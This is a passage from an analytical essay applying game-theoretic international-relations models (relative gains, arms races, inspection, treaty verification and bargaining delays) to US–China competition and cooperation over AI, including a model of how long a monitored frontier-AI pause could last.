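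Grieco's objection to Powell has some force for AI. A government might fear that a rival with better models would set technical standards, attract allies or bargain harder next time, without attacking anyone. Powell's argument covers most of this if "attack" is read broadly, because coercion and hard bargaining also turn a lead into benefits at some cost. It doesn't cover the desire for prestige, though. If officials in Washington or Beijing want to be first for its own sake, some of their aversion to the other's gains is a preference and will remain however costly conflict becomes.

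### How far states can limit their arms

In the worked example, a state can accept or refuse a deal but cannot prepare for the attack it fears. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, can be used to take territory, and give a state more influence over disputes that never lead to war. Both states would save money if they cooperated to arm less, but they can reduce their arms only to the point beyond which one of them would do better to attack. Fearon called this limit the "war constraint".

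A state that spends more to deter its rival has less left for everything else, so peace is worth less to it and war becomes relatively more attractive. Its rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, and the cycle repeats. Fearon contrasted this with the usual account of the security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they are unsure whether their neighbours are peaceful too. In his model, they can arm even without such doubts.

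Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended the model, and the payoffs in their simplest version make the feedback easy to see. Each state receives 1 unit of resources per period and spends a on arms. In peace, the two split disputed issues worth g. A war eliminates the loser. The winner keeps all of g, no longer needs arms, gains a value μ from ruling the loser's territory, and pays a cost c in every period. A state discounts each future period by a factor δ, and its chance of winning is p. Rearranging their payoffs, a war is better than peace for a state if

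p × [g − c + δ(1 + μ)] > g/2 + δ(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the value of peace, which falls as arms spending rises. As an invented example, let g = 0.4, μ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. If both states spend 10 percent of their resources on arms, war is worthwhile only for a state with at least a 65 percent chance of winning. If they spend 30 percent, a 54 percent chance is enough, because peace now requires more arms spending, which a victory would end. Doubling c to 0.4 brings the threshold back up to 61 percent.

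The analogy between arms and computing power is weak here because arms in these models produce nothing that anyone can consume, while a data centre earns money in peacetime. Building more data centres therefore does not make peace less valuable, as building more tanks does. The feedback should be weaker in AI, except for spending that a government would not have undertaken without a rival.

An arms race can also end without an agreement. In the simplest model in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), each state can build one unit of arms per period, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, where m is greater than 1. The states build until one extra unit, built while the other side builds nothing, would no longer be enough to win. They reach that point when each has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs three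 times the defender's arms, they stop after 1 unit each. If it needs 1.5 times, they stop after 3, and if it needs only 1.1 times, after 11. The stopping point rises without limit as m approaches 1.

In a richer version of the model, the stopping point also comes later when war would be less damaging, when the states want territory more, and when each has more trouble detecting the other breaking out. If the build-up would cost too much, the states fight at the beginning instead. A race between the United States and China could therefore end in a stable balance at which both would accept limits, provided that a small extra lead would not be decisive.

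Bressler and colleagues found that a big enough shift towards offence can leave states better off on average than an expensive peace. They defined the offence-defence balance as everything apart from the quantity of arms that raises an attacker's chance of success, including technology, geography and doctrine. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace is then cheap to maintain. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and wars are long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. States also spend less on arms, because an additional weapon matters less than striking first, and the rivalry ends when the winner absorbs the loser.

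Japan's century of civil war is one example. Warlords could not conquer and hold large areas until they gained new weapons and forms of organisation at the end of the sixteenth century. Unification followed, and then more than two centuries of peace.

This is a poor argument for getting the race over with, even for someone who expects AI to give the winner overwhelming superiority. The improvement is an average over winning and being eliminated, and it comes from conquest, not cooperation. Bressler and colleagues pointed out that joining voluntarily would bring the same benefit without a war. They also warned that leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would go. Austria-Hungary in 1914, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories and got years of attrition.

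### What an attack would be

An attack in the AI rivalry could be anything that uses a lead to win concessions or do damage, including theft, sabotage and economic pressure as well as invasion. The term c is whatever the attacker loses by trying it.

Cyberattacks could move c in either direction. If better models make it easy to disable a rival's power grid and hard to prove who did it, c falls, and the state that is behind has more reason to refuse any deal that would widen the gap. If both countries' grids are equally exposed and each can tell who attacked it, c rises because the victim will strike back. If Werbach was right that neither government will give up such attacks, an agreement not to use a lead for cyberattacks is unlikely to remove the problem.

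Sabotage can make a deal possible or ruin it, depending mainly on who can do it first. The earlier deal gives A 14 and B 16, with the exponent at 6. If A can disable some of B's data centres when B attacks, so that B fights as if it held 15, B attacks only if c is below about 2.1, and A can sign even when c is 3. If instead B can sabotage A before attacking, so that A fights as if it held 13, B attacks whenever c is below about 7.3, and A has to refuse even when c is 6.

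Economic retaliation raises c more predictably, but not for every state. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted exports of several of them in April 2025 after the United States raised tariffs. The threat of further restrictions increases what Washington would lose by pressing an advantage in AI. In the example, B decides whether to attack, so only B's cost of conflict determines whether A can safely sign. China's hold over rare earths should therefore make China more willing to accept a deal that favours the United States, but it doesn't reassure Americans about a deal that favours China. If American firms find other suppliers, Beijing should become warier, even if Washington has no hostile plans.

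Telling a rival about an AI accident adds little to its strength in a later conflict, so concern about relative gains should rarely prevent states from setting up a channel for reporting such incidents. Chips add to a rival's strength directly, which makes them similar to the territory in a paper by Fearon on bargaining over things that affect future power. Fearon considered two states separated by a river or mountain range, where gaining land on the far side would give one of them a sudden jump in military advantage. That state cannot commit to not demanding more once it has the land, and the result can be war. Powell (2006) also included bargaining over issues that affect future bargaining power in a list of situations where large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. A government could therefore accept the incident channel and tighten its chip rules without any change in its preferences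 or constraints.

This account can explain why the channel came in 2026 and not earlier only if relative gains or the cost of conflict changed beforehand. In July 2026, Global Times described the United States as lowering its ambitions. If that happened, it would be such a change, because the United States could do less with a smaller expected lead. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had an obvious interest in saying so. It is also unclear how much relative gains can explain if the channel never threatened either side's position.

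### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

Much depends on how steeply power rises with an advantage in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents and then disputes the argument that it rises very steeply. That argument centers on a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. In the worked example, this would correspond to an exponent so high that a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

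The argument that AI could give one country a military advantage over all others starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence could do most or all human work. Large numbers of these systems working together would speed up economic growth and research, and a country whose economy and technology were far ahead of everyone else's could use them to gain military superiority. AI systems may also increasingly do AI research themselves. If each generation helps build a better one sooner, a lead of a few months could grow too quickly for anyone to catch up.

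This view has had influential supporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay was reportedly read in Washington, wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. That same year, a congressional commission on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the Trump administration's 2025 plan said it was imperative to win the race.

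Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, they argued, losing would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist together and might eventually catch up. Most of their case does not depend on this doubt. They argued that even if a decisive advantage is possible, racing towards it increases dangers that the winner would share, such as losing control of the AI. They thought racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but found such certainty implausible, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's.

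Preventive war, one of the dangers on their list, follows from the same logic as A's refusal to sign. Suppose B will reach 16 and A 14 whether or not A agrees, because the change comes from research rather than a deal. With c at 3 and the exponent at 6, A expects 6.3 if it waits for B to attack. If A attacks now, while both hold 10, it has an even chance of winning 20 and expects 7 after subtracting c. So A attacks, although it would much rather have peace at 14. With c at 6, B would not attack later, so A can safely wait. A country that convinces its rivals it is about to gain a decisive lead may therefore be attacked before it gains it, especially if it cannot credibly promise not to use the lead.

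Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive between the United States and China. As long as neither can be sure of destroying the other's arsenal, pressing an advantage too far risks devastating nuclear retaliation, however good the attacker's models are. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way to disable the rival's arsenal, but that requires much more than being ahead in AI. The leader would have to be confident that an untested method would work completely the first time, and its rival would have to fail to notice or respond while the leader prepared. A large economic or military lead seems much easier to achieve than one that removes the rival's ability to retaliate.

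Governments act on their beliefs about how much advantage a lead in AI would bring, and no event has yet tested those beliefs. The Biden and Trump administrations' disagreement over whether the race could be won was largely about this question. A president who stopped believing the race could be won would find more agreements with China acceptable, even if his preferences and the technology stayed the same. Just as easily, one impressive new model could persuade officials in Washington or Beijing that a decisive lead was close, and deals they had considered safe a month earlier would look dangerous.

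## The case that monitoring and enforcement changed

Two governments may agree that a race is dangerous and have no fear of each other's share of the benefits, yet still refuse a joint pause because each expects the other to cheat. Institutionalists, who debated realists over relative gains, saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. In their view, states often want a deal but sign only when they can detect cheating and respond to it, so willingness to cooperate should rise and fall with their ability to do both.

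Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, explained cooperation largely by how far the players' interests coincide, how many players there are, and how much weight a state gives to later dealings when it decides whether to cheat now (the "shadow of the future"). They added that perceptions are often decisive, and that the success of reciprocity depends partly on the institutions within which governments negotiate. Governments have no police force above them, so enforcement mostly means retaliation by the other side, and a government can retaliate only against cheating it has noticed. Keohane had argued in *After Hegemony* that international institutions help even when they cannot punish anyone, because they give governments better information about one another and make further deals easier to negotiate.

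### How soon cheating must come to light

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This can change if the two states expect to play repeatedly. Each can then pause for as long as the other seems to pause, and race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated.

Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round. If d is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, and so on. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for n rounds. A state that keeps the deal gets C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for n rounds and R in every round after that, which is worth [T(1 − dⁿ) + R·dⁿ]/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

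dⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1), the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If a race between the two became much more destructive, so that R was −5, the right-hand side would fall to 2/10, or 0.2. The table gives the lowest d that can sustain a pause in each case.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest d if R = 1 | Lowest d if R = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
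| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

A government whose d is 0.7 would refuse a pause if its rival could cheat for four rounds before anyone noticed, since it knows that both of them would be tempted to cheat. It could accept if inspectors shortened the delay to one round, or if the delay stayed at four rounds but the race became as damaging as in the last column. It ranks the four outcomes in the same order in all three cases.

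The quantity dⁿ is the weight a government puts today on the moment its cheating is detected. A government that expects the contest to end soon, for example because it thinks a decisive lead is a year away, gives that moment little weight, so only very fast detection will deter it from cheating. This makes d hard to classify, because it combines a preference (impatience) with a belief (about how soon the contest will end).

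A more harmful race helps sustain an agreement only while the threat to resume racing is believable. In the earlier AI accident example, racing together was worth −2 and pausing alone was worth −1.5. With those payoffs, a state that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep pausing, and the rival could work this out beforehand. This is why S has to be below −5 in the last column. If governments become frightened enough of the technology, they may no longer be able to credibly make the threat that holds their agreement together.

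Even when the condition holds, the two states may race, because racing remains each state's best reply if it expects the other to race. Better monitoring makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. A high d also makes states bargain harder over the terms, as Fearon argued.

### Demanding agreements and easy ones

States keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, which seems to count against a theory based on enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) discussed a group of scholars who had drawn this conclusion, whom they called the managerial school. These scholars blamed most violations on vague terms, weak administrations and unexpected social or economic change. They recommended technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes, and saw little need for punishment.

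Downs and his co-authors accepted the findings about compliance but not the conclusion drawn from them. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect everyone to break.

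Agreements are harder to enforce when they are deep, meaning that they make states depart a long way from what they would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues gave the example of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty, and that value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. Each country can enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. Larger cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's value, so they require longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

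Measuring depth means guessing what governments would have done without an agreement, and the three admitted that their method was crude. Still, the idea changes what would count as evidence about AI. If Washington and Beijing faithfully told each other about AI accidents for five years, that would be weak evidence that they would keep to a joint pause, because reporting accidents demands much less of them than pausing. Better monitoring should lead to more demanding agreements, but it might not change the rate of compliance, since governments that can enforce more will also attempt more.

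### Why states turn inspectors away

Inspections could ease the fear of cheating that stands in the way of arms agreements, yet governments seldom allow them, even though the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may put the other in danger.

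Their model has a State B that might arm and a State A that would like to prevent it. In each period B can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. A notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, while a successful one soon becomes obvious because B wants to exploit it. A can reward B for not arming and withdraw the reward if it catches B. With d again as the weight on the next period, they can make a deal without inspectors if

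d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × G ≥ d × λ × D − k

Here G is what A and B together save by having a deal, and D is how much better B would do with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the largest reward A could offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

Suppose the things in dispute are worth 1 point per period, or 10 points in total when d is 0.9. B loses 0.1 points on each attempt to arm, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If the two fought now, B would expect 4 points and A 5.5, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 0.5. With the new weapon, B would expect 9. Then G is 0.5 and D is 5, and A has to notice at least 75 percent of B's failed attempts. If A's spies and satellites can detect that many, the two can sign without inspectors; otherwise B has to open its bases and factories.

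Inspectors on a military base see more than they came to check. What they learn about B's defences makes A stronger in any conflict, and in this example even a small gain for A can rule out a deal. Once A expects more than about 5.6 points from a conflict, up from 5.5, no deal can satisfy both sides, because A would rather attack than accept what is left after B gets enough to stay honest. These numbers are invented, but they show how little room there may be for a deal that keeps B honest and stops A from attacking.

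Without this conflict between openness and security, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly A can respond. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman noted in an online appendix that B stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming, to protect its position in a future conflict. A government that refuses inspectors may therefore not be planning to cheat.

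Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure Iraq had no hidden weapons, the inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, so inspections could reveal how he was guarded. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

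Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers, so limits on armies or air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that if France found out, it would stop believing British promises of protection.

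Two comparisons from the Cold War come closer to showing a change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their nuclear forces, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missiles in fixed silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which moved on trucks, but then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the factory's other missiles.

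Satellites changed what each side could check, but the Soviet Union also had far more missiles in 1972 than in 1964, so relative gains may have mattered too. The 1987 treaty has more possible explanations. The sensor eased a constraint, but according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals exaggerated the danger of inspections, which is a change of belief. Soviet preferences may also have changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman calculated that the arms races in their three sets of cases made up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the fear of inspectors caused.

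AI has something in common with both the battleships and the aircraft. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips can serve customers one day and train a more powerful model the next, and nobody can tell which from an aerial photograph. Inspectors who went inside to find out would get close to the models and code that a rival would most want to steal. Rivals should therefore find it easier to limit the number or size of data centres than to limit what runs in them.

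A neutral body could avoid the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether each side had complied. But both governments would have to trust it not to leak, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt it.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Monitoring that is good enough when an agreement begins may not stay good enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. He wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

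The model's results depend on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival starts to cheat and before the breach becomes decisive. The follower begins six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. It would take that long because the follower got 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

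Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's example their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more compute, so it catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if the programme starts one year into the pause, and to 5.74 months if it starts two years in.

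Gan then asked when both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Monitors find evidence of cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so they catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping the deal is worthwhile when this probability is at least (T − C)/(T − R), or 0.32 here. The same fraction appeared in the repeated game, where detection was certain but late, as the minimum weight a government had to give to the day of discovery. In Gan's game it is the minimum probability of detection within the window, because cheating may never be discovered.

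With a shorter window, the monitors need a higher rate of findings, m. Monitoring takes 27 × m points from each country, and neither will accept losing more than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most about 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate the monitors need a window of at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after the cost of monitoring |
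|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They can sustain the pause only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months.

The countries can postpone that date. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and monitors verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and it can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last at least until month 31.8. The game stops applying then, because the planned 36-month pause will end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. The date also depends on how quickly the leader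 can respond to an alarm. If it needs two months to restart its own programme, the date comes earlier, in month 10.9.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The two can't agree at the original cost of monitoring, but they can if that cost is halved. China's progress could therefore make a pause harder to police, even if it also made Washington more eager for one.

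Gan presented all these dates as illustrations. He had no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and on control of AI, and he assumed the cost of monitoring. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date at month 18.9 moves to month 10.9. He also assumed that passing the frozen leader is decisive in itself, but in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

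Under the monitoring in the table, a government that cheated would be worse off on average, but it would still get away with it 68 percent of the time. A country that feared being overtaken would want much closer surveillance and would have to pay for it.

The problem of the empty threat also appears in Gan's model. His game assumes milder risks than his simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3 percent. When he used the simulation's figures in the game, a leader that caught its rival cheating preferred to keep pausing rather than race, so at first no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research had reduced the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat to race credible. The countries could then sustain the pause only until month 10.4.

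In Gan's equations, the catch-up time falls during the pause only because research capacity grows. If the treaty also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time would stay constant. It would also be somewhat longer than 12 months, because no new chips would arrive to speed up a secret programme. Chip makers would strongly oppose such a freeze. Inspectors would have to count chips reliably but would not need to see what the chips were doing.

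Gan counted only the resources that monitoring uses and left out the risk of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman instead treated inspection budgets as usually negligible and the loss of secrets as the main obstacle. If their view holds for AI, halving the cost of inspection would do little to persuade a government that objects to what inspectors might see.

### What governments could check in 2025 and 2026

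*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of the options for verification. It is a working paper for the research organisation RAND, based partly on 18 interviews with experts, and covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months at a time. Verifiers would have to establish that each declared project was what its owner claimed, and that nobody was running an undeclared project in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or across many scattered chips.

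Some checks could be built into the chips. Many chips already have features that allow only approved software to start or that shield data during processing, and companies use these for ordinary cybersecurity. Using them to prove compliance to a foreign government is much harder, because that government would have to trust the chips' designers and makers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

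Other checks would use separate devices that both sides had examined. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and verifiers would rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it accounted for the total. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing data centres, but they would first have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors and build small computing clusters that both sides could guard.

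These methods are meant to do for AI what the sensor did for the missile treaty. They would confirm compliance without requiring a state to hand over its models, data or code. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expected that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip-based checks and the separate devices.

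Governments could get information from people much sooner. They could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and rely on their intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. None of this requires new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government that chose loyal staff and limited how many people knew about the work. Intelligence agencies can also spy without the other side's consent, which makes them the closest equivalent to the observers who counted battleships.

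In mid-2025, intelligence agencies and satellites were operating, and many chips had the security features, though for another purpose. The taps, sensors and treaty inspections were still proposals. In November 2026, Gan still considered it an open question whether declarations of computing facilities, auditable training records and agreed inspections would work for AI.

This largely explains why no government had signed a verified pause, but it does much less to explain why Washington and Beijing became more willing to cooperate in 2026. The incident channel needs no taps or sensors, so the two governments could have set it up in 2023 with the monitoring they had then.

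## The case that states are holding out for better terms

Two governments that both want a deal may still leave it unsigned because they disagree about the terms and each is waiting for the other to give way. This can happen even when both could enforce the deal and neither fears the other's gains. Fearon set out this explanation in 1998, and it complicates one of the institutionalists' main claims, that states cooperate more easily when they care a lot about the future. He agreed that such states can enforce a deal more easily, but argued that they also have more reason to hold out for a better one, because they will live with its terms for longer.

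### First the bargain, then the enforcement

Fearon thought that nearly every attempt at international cooperation begins with a bargain and then runs into a problem of enforcement. Governments can write an arms or trade treaty in many ways and rank the versions differently, so they have to agree on one before they can enforce it. Scholars had tended to sort bargaining and enforcement into separate kinds of problems. They thought states were tempted to cheat in arms control, but only had to settle on the same rule when setting radio or aviation standards.

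In his model, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. In the first phase, each decides how long to insist on its favourite, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In the second, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the chosen deal sets the reward for cooperating.

The states think about the second phase during the first. If they expect cheating to ruin both deals, they have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may discuss inspections, sign something vague or not meet at all. If only one deal would last, the state that likes it less should accept it at once. A standoff therefore requires two deals that would both hold. This is more likely when states are patient and detect cheating quickly, and less likely if one deal is lopsided, because the state with the smaller share has less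 to lose by cheating.

Better monitoring can therefore start a long dispute over terms. Coe and Vaynman credited satellites with making the 1972 missile agreement possible. Fearon agreed that satellites allowed serious talks to begin, but he found that the main obstacles after that were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. If engineers developed a reliable way to monitor data centres, Washington and Beijing might likewise start arguing seriously over how much compute each could have.

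### A standoff in numbers

This illustration is simpler than Fearon's model. States A and B can choose between two deals. One gives A 3 points a year and B 1, and the other gives A 1 and B 3. Without a deal, both get 0. Each state discounts the future at a yearly rate r, which is low for a patient government.

Suppose A is deciding whether to hold out a little longer. Waiting costs it the 1 point a year that it could have by giving in. If B gives in instead, A gets 2 extra points every year from then on, which are worth 2/r today. Let q be the yearly rate at which B gives in. Waiting then brings A an expected gain of q × 2/r per year. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither state knows when the other will quit, and each is indifferent between waiting and giving in. That requires the gain from waiting to equal its cost of 1, so

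q = r × 1/(3 − 1) = r/2

The same holds for B. Either state can end the standoff, so it ends at a rate of r/2 + r/2 = r, and the expected delay is 1/r. That is 2 years if r is 0.5 and 10 years if r is 0.1.

Neither state is hostile or expects the other to cheat. The patient pair takes five times as long because winning is worth 20 points to each state instead of 4, while each year of waiting still loses it 1 point. On average, the points lost by waiting cancel out the points gained by winning, so each state does no better than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day.

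In Fearon's more general formula, the expected delay is the yearly difference between the two deals, divided by the product of r and the two states' combined yearly cost of waiting. The table shows the expected delay for three versions of the example.

| Yearly payoffs | Expected delay if r = 0.5 | Expected delay if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals worth 3 and 1, no deal worth 0 | 2 years | 10 years |
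| Deals worth 3 and 1, no deal worth −3 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Deals worth 2.25 and 1.75, no deal worth 0 | 3 to 4 months | 1.4 years |

An AI accident that made both governments more afraid of having no agreement would move them from the first row to the second. They would settle sooner even though the deals on offer and the means of inspection stayed the same.

States also delay less when an agreement will not matter for long. Fearon noted that central banks quickly agree to support a currency together, whereas Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades. An agreement about today's chips may be out of date in a few years, but whoever writes the first global rules for AI could benefit for much longer, so governments will probably bargain harder over the rules than over chips.

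The model does not always predict a standoff. In one equilibrium, A gives in immediately because it is sure that B never will, and nothing in the model determines which equilibrium the states end up in. Fearon admitted that allowing only two deals was probably his most restrictive assumption. Real governments could settle on a deal between those two, and in the standard models that allow this, governments that know each other's payoffs agree at once.

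### When neither side knows the other's minimum

Governments don't know each other's payoffs, though, and each has an interest in appearing not to need a deal. In a second version of the model, Fearon assumed that winning is worth 1 point a year and that having no deal costs each state between 1 and 2 points a year. Each knows its own cost, c, but not the other's. A state then holds out for

(1/r) × ln(c / (2(c − 1))) years

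When r is 0.1, a state that loses 1.9 points a year without a deal gives in after about six months. A state that loses 1.5 points holds out for four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for 17 years. A state can't prove its strength by announcing that it can manage without a deal, since a weak state would announce the same. Waiting is more convincing because a weak state loses more by doing it.

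At this discount rate, the standoff lasts about 3 years on average, because it ends when the less stubborn state gives in. Fearon put the average delay at (ln 8 − 1)/r, or almost 11 years, but that is how long the more stubborn state is prepared to wait.

The chip trade shows how hard it is to guess the least the other side will accept. In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not know whether China would accept the company's H200 chip even if Washington approved the sale, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). He was sure only that China would refuse deliberately weakened chips. If he couldn't tell what his customers' government would allow, American negotiators were unlikely to know much better.

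### What they disagree about in AI

Disputes of this kind are common in communications, a field that resembles AI in some ways. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that states there mostly disagreed about which mutually beneficial arrangement to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Better information can help states reach this frontier, but it can't settle which point on it they should choose. Krasner found that the outcome depended mostly on relative bargaining power.

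Before the 1970s, states mainly wanted to avoid interfering with one another's signals, and they divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict. New technologies then changed what states wanted from the spectrum and how much power they had, and states began to fight over shares. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They never created a common set of rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

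In AI, the most visible dispute is over American controls on chips. Each side's bargaining power depends on how well it can do without an agreement, and China's position has improved. An industry forecast cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) projected that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share would fall from 34 to 21 percent. Xi had regularly complained to Biden about the controls, but they hardly came up at his September 2026 summit with Trump. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had excluded all national security export controls from the talks.

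Under the model, a stronger China should hold out longer, but it would not necessarily stop asking for access to American chips. Its silence makes more sense if that access had also become less valuable to it. Beijing may also have concluded that Washington would not sell whatever China offered.

Access to models is a newer dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. Chinese institutions could have used it to repair their own systems. Washington might like China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify, but MacCarthy and Schonander warned that Beijing would see pressure to do so as an attempt to make Chinese companies less competitive.

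The two governments also compete to write the rules, as Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reported. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, while members of the G7 group of rich democracies have discussed a coalition led by the United States. Xi wants a governance framework among Global South countries, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South.

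States can put pressure on a holdout by threatening to form a rival group. When talks with Britain over the European single market stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area without it. The threat works less well against a state whose participation the others need, and a limit on the most capable models would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed out.

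### Linking AI to trade

Governments can sometimes escape a standoff by settling two disputes together. Suppose A and B have a second dispute, over tariffs, with the same payoffs as the first. If A gets its way on AI and B on tariffs, each receives 3 + 1 = 4 points a year. Neither has to lose overall, so both have less reason to wait. Keohane thought international institutions helped with such exchanges by bringing many issues into one place.

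Linkage can also delay a deal. If B refuses to set up a useful AI channel until A lowers its tariffs, a tariff dispute holds up an AI agreement that neither side opposes. Linkage also raises the stakes, because the side that loses on tariffs has more to regret.

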